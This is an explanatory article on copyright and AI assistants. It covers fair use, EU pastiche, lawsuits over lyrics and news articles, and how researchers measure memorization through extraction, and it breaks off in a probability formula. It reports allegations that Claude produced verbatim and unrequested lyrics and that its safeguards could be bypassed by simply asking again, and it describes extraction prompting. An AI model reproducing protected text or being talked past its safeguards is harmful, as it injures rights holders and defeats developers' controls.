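# How AI assistants should handle requests built on copyrighted characters and works

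## What copyright protects and what people ask assistants for

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights that the law gives to the person who writes, draws, composes or films an original work. People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for text or pictures that involve someone else's work, such as the words of a song, a bedtime story about a film character, or a poster in the style of a living illustrator. An assistant's developer has to decide in advance which of these requests the assistant should carry out. That decision depends largely, but not entirely, on copyright law, which treats similar-looking requests quite differently.

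Agatha Christie's *The Murder at the Vicarage* (1930) is the first novel about Miss Marple, an elderly amateur detective. One user asks an assistant to recite its first chapter. Another asks for a new story in which Miss Marple investigates a death on a cruise ship. A third asks for a drawing of her, and a fourth asks for a village mystery in Christie's style with entirely new characters. We will assume for now that the novel is still under copyright, as it is in Britain and was in the United States until the end of 2025.

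An assistant that recites chapter one of a book is making a copy, and the right to copy is the oldest right a copyright owner has. A pianist who records a song from memory has copied it, and a model that reproduces a chapter from what it retained in training is in much the same position. Changing a few words doesn't avoid infringement, because courts ask whether the result is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. Under US law, someone who copies without realizing it still infringes, although a court may reduce the damages.

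The cruise-ship story may need the owner's permission even if it repeats none of Christie's sentences, because the owner also has the right to authorize derivative works. These are new works based on an existing one, such as translations, sequels, stage versions and films. Whether that right covers a sequel with a wholly new plot depends largely on whether Miss Marple is a protected character, meaning one distinctive enough for copyright to cover her apart from any single story. US courts have more than one test for that. The drawing raises the same question. It can also involve a second owner, since a picture that closely follows the Miss Marple of a particular film may borrow from the film as well as from the book.

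The mystery with a new cast is different because copyright covers expression (the particular words, images or sounds of a work) but not ideas, facts or general style. An English village, a body in the vicar's study, suspects who confess too readily and a spinster who notices everything are all ideas, as are dry dialogue and clues left in plain view. Imitating Christie's style therefore takes nothing her estate owns, as long as the new story doesn't reproduce her sentences, scenes or characters.

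The line between ideas and expression is a matter of degree. The classic US treatment is Judge Learned Hand's 1930 opinion in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures*. A playwright had sued over a film with a set-up similar to that of her Broadway comedy, in which the children of a Jewish family and an Irish family marry. Hand observed that any play can be described in more and more general terms until the description is too general for anyone to own. He found that the film had taken only the general theme and some stock figures, and he admitted that nobody had ever been able to fix the boundary. For an assistant, this means that "write about an old lady who solves murders in a village" uses only an idea, while "retell *The Murder at the Vicarage* scene by scene in your own words" would take a good deal of the novel's expression, even if the retelling copied none of its sentences.

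### When a work becomes free

When copyright expires, a work enters the public domain, where anyone may copy and adapt it. For older published works, the US term runs to the end of the 95th calendar year after publication. Works from 1930 entered the US public domain on January 1, 2026 (Tucker, 2025, *Lifecycle of Copyright*, Library of Congress copyright blog), so anything published before 1931 is now in the public domain there. Works from 1931 will follow on January 1, 2027. LLRX's *January 1, 2026 is Public Domain Day* (2025) lists William Faulkner's *As I Lay Dying*, the first four Nancy Drew novels and *The Murder at the Vicarage* among the literary works that entered in 2026.

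An assistant can now lawfully carry out all four requests for an American reader, and if it refuses to recite the chapter, it is withholding text that any publisher in the United States may print. In Britain, most copyrights last for the author's life plus 70 years. Christie died in 1976, so the novel is under copyright there until the end of 2046, and an answer that is lawful in the United States can infringe copyright in Britain.

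The 95-year rule also has limits that an assistant could easily get wrong. It doesn't apply to most works created since 1978, whose term in the United States is generally the author's life plus 70 years. Many books from 1931 to 1963 are already in the public domain because their owners never filed the renewal that the law then required. Sound recordings have a different term from compositions, so the recordings that entered the public domain in 2026 date from 1925, while the compositions date from 1930. The song "I Got Rhythm" is therefore in the public domain, but most of the famous recordings of it are still under copyright.

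Characters complicate the dates further because they can keep changing for decades after they first appear. Each work in a series has its own copyright, which covers only what that work added. When the first story's copyright expires, the character as it appeared in that story becomes free to use, but traits introduced in later stories stay protected until the copyrights on those stories expire. Betty Boop is a recent example. Smithsonian Magazine's *Happy Public Domain Day to All Who Celebrate* describes her debut in a 1930 cartoon as an unnamed singer. This early version, which had floppy dog's ears, entered the US public domain in 2026. The human Betty with hoop earrings came later and will enter the public domain later. Bentley University's *Public Domain Day 2026* gives a similar caution about Disney's Pluto, who appeared in 1930 under the name Rover. That original version is free to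 use, but the familiar one is still under copyright.

Copyright owners have tried to use later stories to keep a whole character protected. In *Klinger v. Conan Doyle Estate* (2014), Arthur Conan Doyle's estate argued that nobody should be free to use Sherlock Holmes while any of the stories remained under copyright, because Holmes was a complex character whom Conan Doyle had not finished until the last ones. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected this. It held that anyone could use Holmes as he appeared in the stories whose copyright had expired, and that copyright still protected only what the ten remaining stories added.

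Under this rule, an American user can have a new story about Miss Marple as the sharp-tongued gossip of 1930, but *The Body in the Library*, published in 1942, stays under US copyright until the end of 2037. A model trained on every Marple book, and probably on many descriptions of the television versions, will tend to blend them unless someone asks it not to. The assistant can avoid this fairly simply by working from the 1930 book and leaving out later plots and companions, provided it can tell which details came later.

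### Fair use in the United States

A work can be under copyright and a particular use of it lawful all the same. Fair use is the US rule that permits some unlicensed uses, and Section 107 of the Copyright Act lists four factors for judges to weigh:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the original work, with creative works getting more protection than factual ones;
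3. how much of the original the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the original, or on its value.

Judges weigh the four fair use factors together, case by case, without a formula. This makes fair use flexible but hard to turn into a rule for a machine. Most of the argument is about the first and fourth factors, and two Supreme Court decisions govern how courts read them.

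*Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994) concerned the rap group 2 Live Crew, which recorded a crude parody of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman". An appeals court ruled against the group, largely because the record was commercial. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. It called a new work transformative if it adds something, with a further purpose or a different character, rather than merely taking the place of the original. The more transformative a use is, the less its commercial nature counts against it. Because a parody needs to borrow from its target for the audience to recognize the joke, the group could take the song's opening line and famous bass riff, though perhaps not repeat the riff as often as it did.

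*Campbell* distinguished two kinds of market harm under the fourth factor. A parody may destroy demand for the original by ridiculing it, and copyright offers no remedy for that. The harm that counts is substitution, where people choose the new work over the original or a version the owner might have licensed. The justices sent the case back partly because nobody had produced evidence about the market for a non-parody rap version of the song.

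For nearly thirty years lower courts relied heavily on the word "transformative", and some came close to applying it to any new work with a new meaning. *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) narrowed that approach. In 1984 the photographer Lynn Goldsmith had licensed her portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine for a single use, as a reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol, but Warhol made a whole series from it. After Prince died in 2016, the foundation that manages Warhol's work licensed another picture from the series to Condé Nast for a commemorative cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. The foundation argued that Warhol had changed a vulnerable young man into an icon. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that this was not enough. The photograph and the print served substantially the same purpose in that transaction, as portraits of Prince for a magazine about Prince,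 and the use was commercial. When both conditions hold, the first factor will probably go against the user unless there is some further justification for the copying, such as commenting on the original.

Part of the reasoning was that a derivative work, such as a film of a novel, nearly always adds new expression and meaning. If that alone made a use fair, the owner's right to authorize adaptations would mean very little.

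Together the two decisions sort the Miss Marple requests fairly well, still assuming the book is under copyright. A full chapter has almost no claim to fair use, because it is a large part of a creative work, it serves the same purpose as the original, and a reader who has it need not buy the book. Three sentences quoted in an essay on Christie's use of unreliable witnesses have a strong claim. A sketch that mocks how often people die around Miss Marple is close to *Campbell*. The cruise-ship story, written without parody, is harder to judge. Before 2023 a lawyer might have defended it by pointing to all its new material, but since *Warhol* the lawyer has to explain why its purpose differs from that of a sequel the estate could have licensed.

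Neither decision had to address whose purpose counts when a company's machine copies a work at a user's request. The user may be a pupil doing homework, and the company may be selling subscriptions. *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services* (1996) offers some guidance. The court held that a commercial copy shop that printed course readers for students could not rely on the students' educational purpose. An AI company is not quite a copy shop, since its product also writes new material, but the comparison looks uncomfortably close when an assistant recites a chapter.

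### Quotation, parody and pastiche in Europe

The European Union has no general fair-use rule. Its 2001 copyright directive sets out a closed list of exceptions, and a use that fits none of them needs permission even if it is harmless. The exceptions that matter most for assistants are quotation, for purposes such as criticism or review, and a joint exception for caricature, parody and pastiche. The quotation exception is narrow because the person quoting must engage with the work in some way and take no more than the purpose requires. It covers three sentences quoted in an essay, but not a whole chapter. In *Deckmyn* (2014), the EU's top court defined parody as something that evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and expresses humour or mockery.

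Pastiche remained undefined until April 2026, when the CJEU ruled in a dispute about two seconds of music. In 1997 the producers of the song "Nur mir" had looped a short rhythm sample from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk, and the litigation has gone on for more than twenty years. According to the court's press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'* (2026), pastiche covers a creation that evokes one or more existing works, is noticeably different from them, and uses some of their protected characteristic elements to engage in a recognizable artistic or creative dialogue with them. The dialogue can be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. The main difference from parody is that pastiche need not be funny.

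The judges also held that pastiche does not cover every creative reuse, and that it excludes concealed imitation and plagiarism. Nobody has to prove what the creator intended. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognize the pastiche. This could matter a good deal for AI output, since there is no useful way to establish a machine's intent. *From Sampling to Generative AI* (2026), a case commentary on the ruling, argues that the court's flexible definition may include some AI-generated outputs. It adds that the EU's three-step test, which bars exceptions from conflicting with the normal exploitation of a work, could still restrict them.

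The mystery with a new cast needs no exception, because it borrows only Christie's manner and takes no protected elements. The pastiche exception matters for the new Marple story and for the drawing. A story that sets Miss Marple's village gossip against a modern forensic laboratory is plainly in dialogue with the originals. That is much harder to say of a story that simply gives readers another Marple mystery, and the ruling doesn't settle whether such a story counts as pastiche. The law also varies somewhat between EU countries, because the EU made these exceptions compulsory only for certain online uses. Germany chose to apply them offline as well, as Mondaq explains.

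Britain added similar exceptions to its statute in 2014, but it also requires the use to be "fair dealing", which raises questions about quantity and market harm that resemble the US factors. The use must still fit one of the listed purposes first. British courts may consider EU rulings made since Brexit but need not follow them, and the leading British decision on pastiche is stricter in tone. In 2022 a London judge rejected both parody and pastiche as defences for a dinner show in which actors played the characters of the sitcom *Only Fools and Horses* in a new setting. The judge did not consider moving someone else's characters into a restaurant to be an imitation of style.

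### Lawful training and lawful output

Much of the public argument about AI and copyright concerns training, when a developer copies huge numbers of works to build a model. Whether the finished assistant copies a work when it responds to a user is a separate legal question. Two US cases show, in opposite ways, that these questions are separate.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of Claude for using their books. Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training a language model on the books was fair use, and he called it "exceedingly transformative". He refused to excuse the millions of copies that Anthropic had downloaded from pirate sites to build a permanent library. That part of the case led to a settlement of $1.5 billion, which the court approved in July 2026, as Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where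 Licensing Markets Exist*, reports. (*Kadrey v. Meta*, which another judge of the same court decided two days after Alsup's ruling, also went the developer's way, on different reasoning about market harm.)

Alsup did not decide whether Claude's outputs infringed copyright, which is the more important question here. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy of their books, and he noted that the case would have been different if they had. The settlement also left claims about outputs unresolved. So *Bartz* does not protect an assistant that recites the first chapter of a book, even if its training was entirely lawful.

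Copying text to train an AI system can infringe copyright even if the system never shows that text to users. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which nobody owns. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to train it, each pairing a legal question with several graded passages. The memo writers took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. The finished search engine never showed users a headnote. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided on September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit still upheld a ruling that copying 2,243 headnotes infringed copyright and was not fair use.

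Its handling of the four factors, which Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, goes through one by one, is a good example of *Warhol*'s influence:

- On purpose, Ross argued that feeding headnotes to a machine is nothing like showing them to lawyers. The judges looked past the training step to the product, found that both companies were helping people to find relevant law, and called the use "minimally transformative, at best".
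- The nature of the work leaned slightly towards Ross, since headnotes are mostly factual.
- On the amount, it did not help that Ross had used a tiny fraction of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. Each one is a complete work, and Ross could have written its questions from the free opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote.
- On the market, Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw.

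People disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills presents it as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The opinion states a narrower holding, which rests on a direct competitor having used the material for a highly similar purpose. Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and pointed out that Ross's system generated no new expression. Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI: no generative model, source texts of low creativity, and head-to-head competition. The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on December 2, 2026, but Ross's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court, according to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026).

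Neither ruling establishes how an assistant should handle the four Miss Marple requests, and the method in *Ross* gives the assistant's maker little reassurance. If a court looks past the technical steps to what a product does for its users, a recited chapter is a copy that someone reads in place of the book.

An assistant can recite a chapter because of memorization, which means that training stored the text in the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a way that lets the model reproduce it. Alsup assumed for the purposes of his ruling that Anthropic's models had memorized the authors' books. On the facts before him, no infringing text reached users because Anthropic used an output filter, which is software outside the model that checks a response and blocks or changes it. Companies also try to shape what the model attempts. They publish behaviour rules, which are written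 statements of how a model should act, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. A company, or a developer building on its model, can also add a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation. For example, the system prompt for a children's reading app might include an instruction to use only books in the public domain.

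## Requests for the exact words of songs, poems, books and articles

Someone who asks an assistant for the words of a song wants a copy of them, so the hard questions about characters and sequels mostly don't come up. The assistant only has to decide whether to make the copy. Five questions, taken in order, will usually settle that:

1. Is the text under copyright?
2. How much of it does the user want?
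3. What do they want it for?
4. Where would the words come from: the model's memory, a web search, or something the user uploaded?
5. If the assistant doesn't give the text, what can it give instead?

If the text is in the public domain, the assistant can give all of it and skip the other four questions. For a famous work, knowing roughly when it appeared is usually enough to tell. Most mistakes involve newer versions of old works. Emily Wilson's 2017 translation of Homer's *Odyssey* is under copyright, even though the original is free to copy. Emily Dickinson died in 1886, yet many anthologies print her poems from a 1955 edition in which Harvard claims copyright.

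A user's assurance that a song is free to copy shouldn't count for much, because anyone who wants the lyrics can say it. A publication date is more useful, since the assistant can compare it with what it knows. The assistant may be unsure about an obscure work, but a web search can often settle the question. If it's still unsure, it can quote a little and admit that it doesn't know the date for certain, which is better than reciting the whole work or claiming with false confidence that it's under copyright.

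No US statute sets a number of words that anyone may copy. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled against a magazine that had printed about 300 words from the 200,000-word manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs, partly because they came from the most important passages and the book wasn't out yet. An assistant therefore needs its own working limit. A line or two of a song, a few lines of a longer poem and a paragraph of a book are all fairly cautious, though these rules of thumb wouldn't bind a court. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, because a user who gets two lines per message can collect an entire song in twenty messages.

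The user's purpose matters most when they want more than a phrase but less than the whole work. The case for quoting is strongest when the user means to discuss the passage, as with the three sentences in the essay on Christie. An assistant can't check whether someone is really writing a review, but it has little need to, because a user who lied would get only a couple of lines. A stated purpose is a much weaker reason to supply the whole text, because hardly any purpose requires getting it from the assistant rather than from a book or a licensed website.

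The risks also depend on where the words come from. A model that recites from memory gives the user text they didn't have, and often gets it wrong. It may drop a verse, merge two songs or invent a line that fits, leaving the user with an inaccurate text that is still close enough to the original to infringe. A web search makes errors less likely, but if the assistant copies the full text into the chat, the user no longer needs to visit the site that published it. A short extract with a link mostly avoids this problem.

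Requests are easiest to handle when the user uploads the text. They already have the words, so an assistant that corrects, explains or reformats them isn't giving anyone a substitute for the original. The exception is when a user pastes the first verse and asks for the rest, which the model would have to supply from memory.

When an assistant declines to reproduce a text, the best alternative depends on why the person asked. Someone who remembers only half a line wants the title of the song. Someone learning the song wants a link to a licensed page, and perhaps a note on how the song is structured. A person writing a wedding card may be just as happy with new verses on the same theme. Someone who only wanted to sing along doesn't need a lecture on copyright, so one sentence is enough to decline the text.

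### Five requests worked through

Suppose a user asks for the full lyrics of a copyrighted song that came out this spring, for the same reason anyone looks up lyrics. The assistant should decline, say what the song is about if that helps, and link to a licensed page. The main argument for giving the lyrics, answered below, is convenience, since the user will find them elsewhere within seconds. There is also a practical reason to decline. If the song appeared after the model's training ended, the model has no text to recall and may make up plausible lyrics.

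A second user is reviewing an album and wants to quote two lines from one of its songs. The assistant should give the lines, preferably inside the sentence of the review that discusses them, and suggest checking them against the album's booklet. Two lines are a small part of the song and can't replace it for a reader of the review. The argument for refusing is that a flat ban is simpler to apply and harder to get around. The system prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 comes close to such a ban by ruling out lyrics even in part, as Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*. The law doesn't require this much caution, and counting the lines quoted over the whole conversation deals with most of the risk. But a two-line chorus may be the part everyone knows, so the assistant should be a little more careful with a hook than with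 a line from the second verse.

The third request is for Keats's "To Autumn", which opens with "Season of mists and mellow fruitfulness". Keats published it in 1820, and it is in the public domain everywhere. The assistant should recite all 33 lines without asking why the user wants them. The only reason to refuse would be the worry that a model that recites poems freely will also recite copyrighted ones, and the publication date shows that this poem isn't one of them. A modern editor's notes on the ode have their own copyright, so the assistant should not treat them the same way.

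Translation is a harder case, because a translation is a derivative work and often uses the whole text. Suppose a user pastes in a poem by Wisława Szymborska, who died in 2012 and whose work is still under copyright, and asks what it says in English. The user supplied the text, wants to understand it, and isn't offering the result to anyone else. A private translation like this has a reasonable claim to fair use, and it would be odd for an assistant to refuse to explain a poem the user already has.

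The assistant should translate the Szymborska poem fairly literally, with notes where the Polish is ambiguous. If the user mentions a magazine or a website, it should add that publishing a translation needs permission. It should also make its own translation, because English versions of many Szymborska poems are in print and under copyright, and a model that has memorized one could easily reproduce it while appearing to translate.

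When a user sends a link to a paywalled newspaper article and asks for the text, the assistant shouldn't recite the article from memory, look for a pirated copy, or try to get around the paywall, which may break separate rules on access controls. Copyright doesn't protect the facts in a news story, so the assistant can report them in its own words, point to free coverage of the same events, and mention that many public libraries offer newspaper access. If the user subscribes and pastes the article in, the assistant can summarize it or answer questions about it.

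People who can't afford a subscription still have an interest in the news, which is a good reason for an assistant to share an article's facts freely, but not to reproduce its text. A summary can also be too close to the original if it follows the article paragraph by paragraph. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York let a group of publishers pursue a claim that the AI company Cohere had infringed their copyright with close summaries of their articles.

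### Why lyrics get the strictest treatment

Most songs are only a few hundred words long, so an assistant can print a whole song, but not a whole novel, in one response. An extract that would be trivial in a novel is a large share of a song, so the usual compromise of giving the user a paragraph doesn't work for lyrics.

Models also tend to memorize popular lyrics, because dozens of websites carry the same words and the training data repeats them. Developers try to remove duplicates before training but miss some. In a brief in the first lawsuit described below, Anthropic (2024) conceded that "some shorter texts may slip through" its defences when a user tries to extract them.

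The third reason is that there is already a market for the right to display lyrics. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a group of music publishers say that they license lyrics to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music and two large aggregators, LyricFind and Musixmatch, and that the aggregators sublicense them to search engines such as Google. Technology companies can therefore buy the right to show lyrics, which makes it easier to argue that unlicensed lyrics in a chatbot replace a product that is already sold.

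Poems are just as short, and models memorize the famous ones too, but poems have no comparable market for online display. US courts can also award up to $150,000 in damages for each work that someone wilfully infringes, and a song counts as one work just as a thousand-page novel does. At that rate, 20,000 songs come to $3 billion. Developers therefore have good reason to worry more about songs than their length would suggest.

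The obvious objection to withholding lyrics is that they are easy to find online, so it's hard to see what an assistant protects by refusing to provide them. Anthropic cited this availability in 2024, when it argued that typical users don't ask Claude for existing lyrics because "song lyrics are available from a slew of freely accessible websites".

Concord Music Group's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) points out that lyric sites are free to readers because the sites have paid for a licence. Not every site has one, but being able to read a text for free doesn't give someone permission to copy it, just as hearing a song on the radio doesn't give them permission to copy the song.

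That settles the text's legal status, but not whether an assistant does harm by repeating it. One recited chorus costs a publisher almost nothing. Under the fourth fair use factor, however, courts also consider what would happen if everyone did the same. If every major assistant showed full lyrics on request, many people would stop visiting lyric sites, and Google might have little reason to keep paying for lyrics that its competitors used for free. This is a prediction, with little evidence to support it.

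According to Sookman (2025), in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*, Judge Eumi Lee, who has the publishers' case in California, found no evidence in March 2025 that training Claude on lyrics had reduced the licence fees that publishers earn. She wrote that lyric sites "provide entirely different services and do not compete with Claude".

Her finding concerned training, and by then Anthropic had promised the court that it would keep its safeguards against lyric output. An assistant that withholds lyrics doesn't compete with lyric sites, but printing them on request would bring it much closer to doing so. The ruling therefore gives little support to the idea that assistants could supply lyrics harmlessly.

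The case for supplying lyrics is also weaker when they are easy to find elsewhere. If a licensed site has them, a user who gets a link instead loses only a few seconds. Refusing is worse for the user when a song is so obscure that no site has its lyrics, but a model is also least likely to remember those lyrics correctly.

The objection that lyrics are easy to find anyway is much stronger against an outright ban on quotation. Refusing to give a reviewer two lines that every lyric site displays protects no market that anyone has identified. Easy availability is therefore a reason to quote short passages freely and to keep refusals of full lyrics brief and friendly, but it doesn't justify reciting the whole song.

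### What owners allege and what courts have decided

Of four disputes especially relevant to exact text, only the German one has produced a ruling on whether an assistant's output infringed copyright, and that ruling is under appeal.

The publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in Nashville in October 2023 over the lyrics to 500 songs, and the case later moved to California. They alleged that Claude would supply all or much of the lyrics to songs such as "American Pie" and "Uptown Funk" on request. They also alleged that it produced lyrics nobody had requested, such as lines from "American Pie" when they asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly. Asking what the user wants won't catch a case like this, so an assistant also has to check its own response for memorized text.

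Anthropic replied that any such output was a bug, and that Claude had already refused some of the publishers' own requests, such as one for Gloria Gaynor's "I Will Survive". It also argued that the publishers had no evidence that anyone except their own agents had gotten the lyrics out of Claude. Under US law, someone is generally a direct infringer only if their own conduct caused the copying, and Anthropic argued that the person who types the prompt causes it.

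Concord Music Group and the other publishers reject this in their 2026 motion, arguing that copies supplied to an investigator still count. They add that Anthropic chose the training text, so it makes no sense to blame users, some of whom never asked for the lyrics they got. They say that Claude produced verbatim or near-verbatim lyrics for all 499 songs now in the suit.

The two sides agree almost entirely on how an assistant should behave. The publishers quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that everyone agrees models "shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". Anthropic (2023) took the same position in comments to the US Copyright Office less than two weeks after the suit began. They disagree about who is responsible when the safeguards fail and whether Anthropic could lawfully train on the lyrics.

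This shared ground made a partial agreement possible, which the court approved in January 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), Anthropic must keep its existing safeguards and apply similar ones to new models and products. It may change them as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the safeguards aren't blocking lyrics, they can notify Anthropic in writing. Anthropic must then investigate and explain when and how it will fix the problem, or say clearly that it won't, and the publishers can go back to the judge.

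The agreement doesn't specify a maximum failure rate, what the safeguards are, or how much of a song Claude may quote. Universal said that Anthropic was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about output, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*. This overstates the agreement, which expressly denies any admission of liability.

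The agreement resolved the publishers' request for an order on output while the case continues. In March 2025, Judge Lee denied their separate request for an order against training on their lyrics. She also found that the publishers hadn't adequately alleged that Anthropic knew of infringement by other people, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025).

The publishers revised their complaint, and in October 2025 she let them pursue claims that Anthropic was liable for what its users did. To support the claim that Anthropic profited from its users' infringement, the publishers alleged that it earns money each time a user asks for lyrics and again when Claude supplies them, according to Loeb & Loeb. The publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, the night before Anthropic filed its own motion, according to Anthropic's filing as summarized in PayAuthors'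 *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The main remaining question about output is whether Anthropic itself makes the copy when Claude prints a lyric.

Judge Lee heard arguments from both sides on October 21, 2026. She appeared open to Anthropic's fair use defence for training and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which mix existing words into something new, might also be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a further hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. She may therefore treat recited, garbled and new lyrics differently. She had not ruled by October 24, when PayAuthors published *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed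 lyrics* (2026).

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell also sued Anthropic and two of its co-founders, Amodei and Benjamin Mann, on August 28, 2026, over what the publishers describe as tens of thousands of songs. Much of the complaint concerns pirated books and songbooks, but two claims about output are relevant here.

Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that Claude routinely reproduces lyrics word for word without naming the song or its writer, particularly when a user asks for "new" lyrics in the style of an existing song or songwriter. Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026) reports a further allegation, that users can get past Anthropic's safeguards just by asking again. If that is right, counting requests over a whole conversation matters as much as refusing the first one.

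No court has tested these allegations yet. An Anthropic spokesperson told Blake Brittain of Reuters that the suit recycled allegations from earlier cases by the same lawyers, and that Anthropic would defend itself. Universal, Concord and ABKCO had filed a related suit, their second, in January 2026 over more than 20,000 songs. In early November, a judge dismissed its claims against Anthropic and Amodei but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

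The leading case about articles is the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, filed in New York in December 2023. The newspaper's lawyers attached 100 examples in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, continued a Times article nearly word for word when prompted with its opening. They also complained that Microsoft's search chatbot could fetch a current article and repeat much of it. This is another form of the paywall problem, because the text comes from a live web page and the model needn't have memorized it.

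OpenAI called memorized output a rare bug and accused the Times of manipulating prompts to get it. That argument has some force for ordinary users, who seldom paste in the first paragraphs of an article to get the next ones, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the model had kept the text. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. The suit has since joined a larger group of cases by authors and news publishers, which were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

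GEMA, a German organization that collects royalties for more than 100,000 composers, songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had produced in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that both "the memorisation in the language models" and the reproduction of the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright, according to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*.

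The judges held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the output because it had chosen the training data and built the models. Anthropic argues the opposite in California, but German and American law define direct infringement differently, and Judge Lee does not have to consider the German ruling. However, the Munich judges dismissed GEMA's separate claim that ChatGPT had harmed its members' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, as PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) explains.

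The judges recognized that a developer can't easily remove a text from a finished model, but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that developers may need to combine several measures, such as output filters, licences and retraining. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The case could still reach the CJEU. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that a Hungarian case raising similar questions was already before that court when the Munich judges ruled.

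The ruling on memorization reaches further than the ruling on output, which a developer can comply with by preventing its assistant from reciting lyrics. If the ruling on memorization survives the appeal, a developer could infringe copyright in Germany even if its assistant never showed anyone a lyric, as long as the model had stored the words and somebody could extract them.

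## How much protected text models have memorized, and how it is measured

Researchers test whether a model has memorized the words of a song or a novel mainly by extraction, which means getting the model to output them. If the model outputs a long and distinctive passage that the prompt didn't supply, its parameters must have encoded that passage in some form. Failing to extract a text is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't memorized it, because a different prompt might have worked.

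Neither memorization nor extraction shows that an author has lost sales to the model, which is the market substitution that counts under the fourth fair use factor. A model could memorize an entire novel and never output it to a user. A researcher could extract hundreds of scattered paragraphs from that novel without getting anything a reader would accept in place of the book. Copyright owners sometimes treat extracted paragraphs as lost sales, and developers sometimes treat a lack of lost sales as evidence that the model stored nothing.

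### Why a match has to be long

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Researchers usually count a match as evidence of memorization only if the model reproduces at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 37 English words. They set the minimum this high to rule out coincidence. A short phrase like "she looked at him and" appears in thousands of novels, and any model that writes competent fiction will eventually produce it, whichever novels it was trained on.

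Each extra word in a passage multiplies the number of possible wordings. If a writer had just five plausible choices for every word, there would be about 3,000 possible five-word phrases and about 7 × 10²⁵ possible 37-word passages. Grammar and habit narrow the choices in real prose, but a chance match of 37 words is still extremely unlikely unless the passage is a stock text such as a copyright notice.

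Researchers use the 50-token minimum as a standard of evidence, but it has no legal force. The chorus of a song may be shorter than 50 tokens (about 37 words) and still be protected. If a model changes one word in every thirty, its output will never contain a countable match, although it would be close enough to the original to infringe.

### From words to probabilities

The simplest extraction test gives a model the start of a passage and checks whether it continues with the exact text. But assistants normally choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt may produce the passage once and not the next time. Measuring how likely the model is to produce the passage is therefore more informative than a single yes-or-no result.

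At each step, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far. To produce a particular 50-token passage it has to pick the right first token, then the right second token given the first, and so on to the end. The chance of producing the whole passage is the product of those probabilities:

p = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Suppose the probabilities of the 50 correct tokens have a geometric mean of 0.95. Then p, their product, is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077, so the model produces the passage about once in 13 tries. If the mean is 0.80, p falls to about 0.000014, or once in 70,000 tries. A modest drop in the average probability per token therefore makes the passage more than 5,000 times less likely.

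Users can also try again. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

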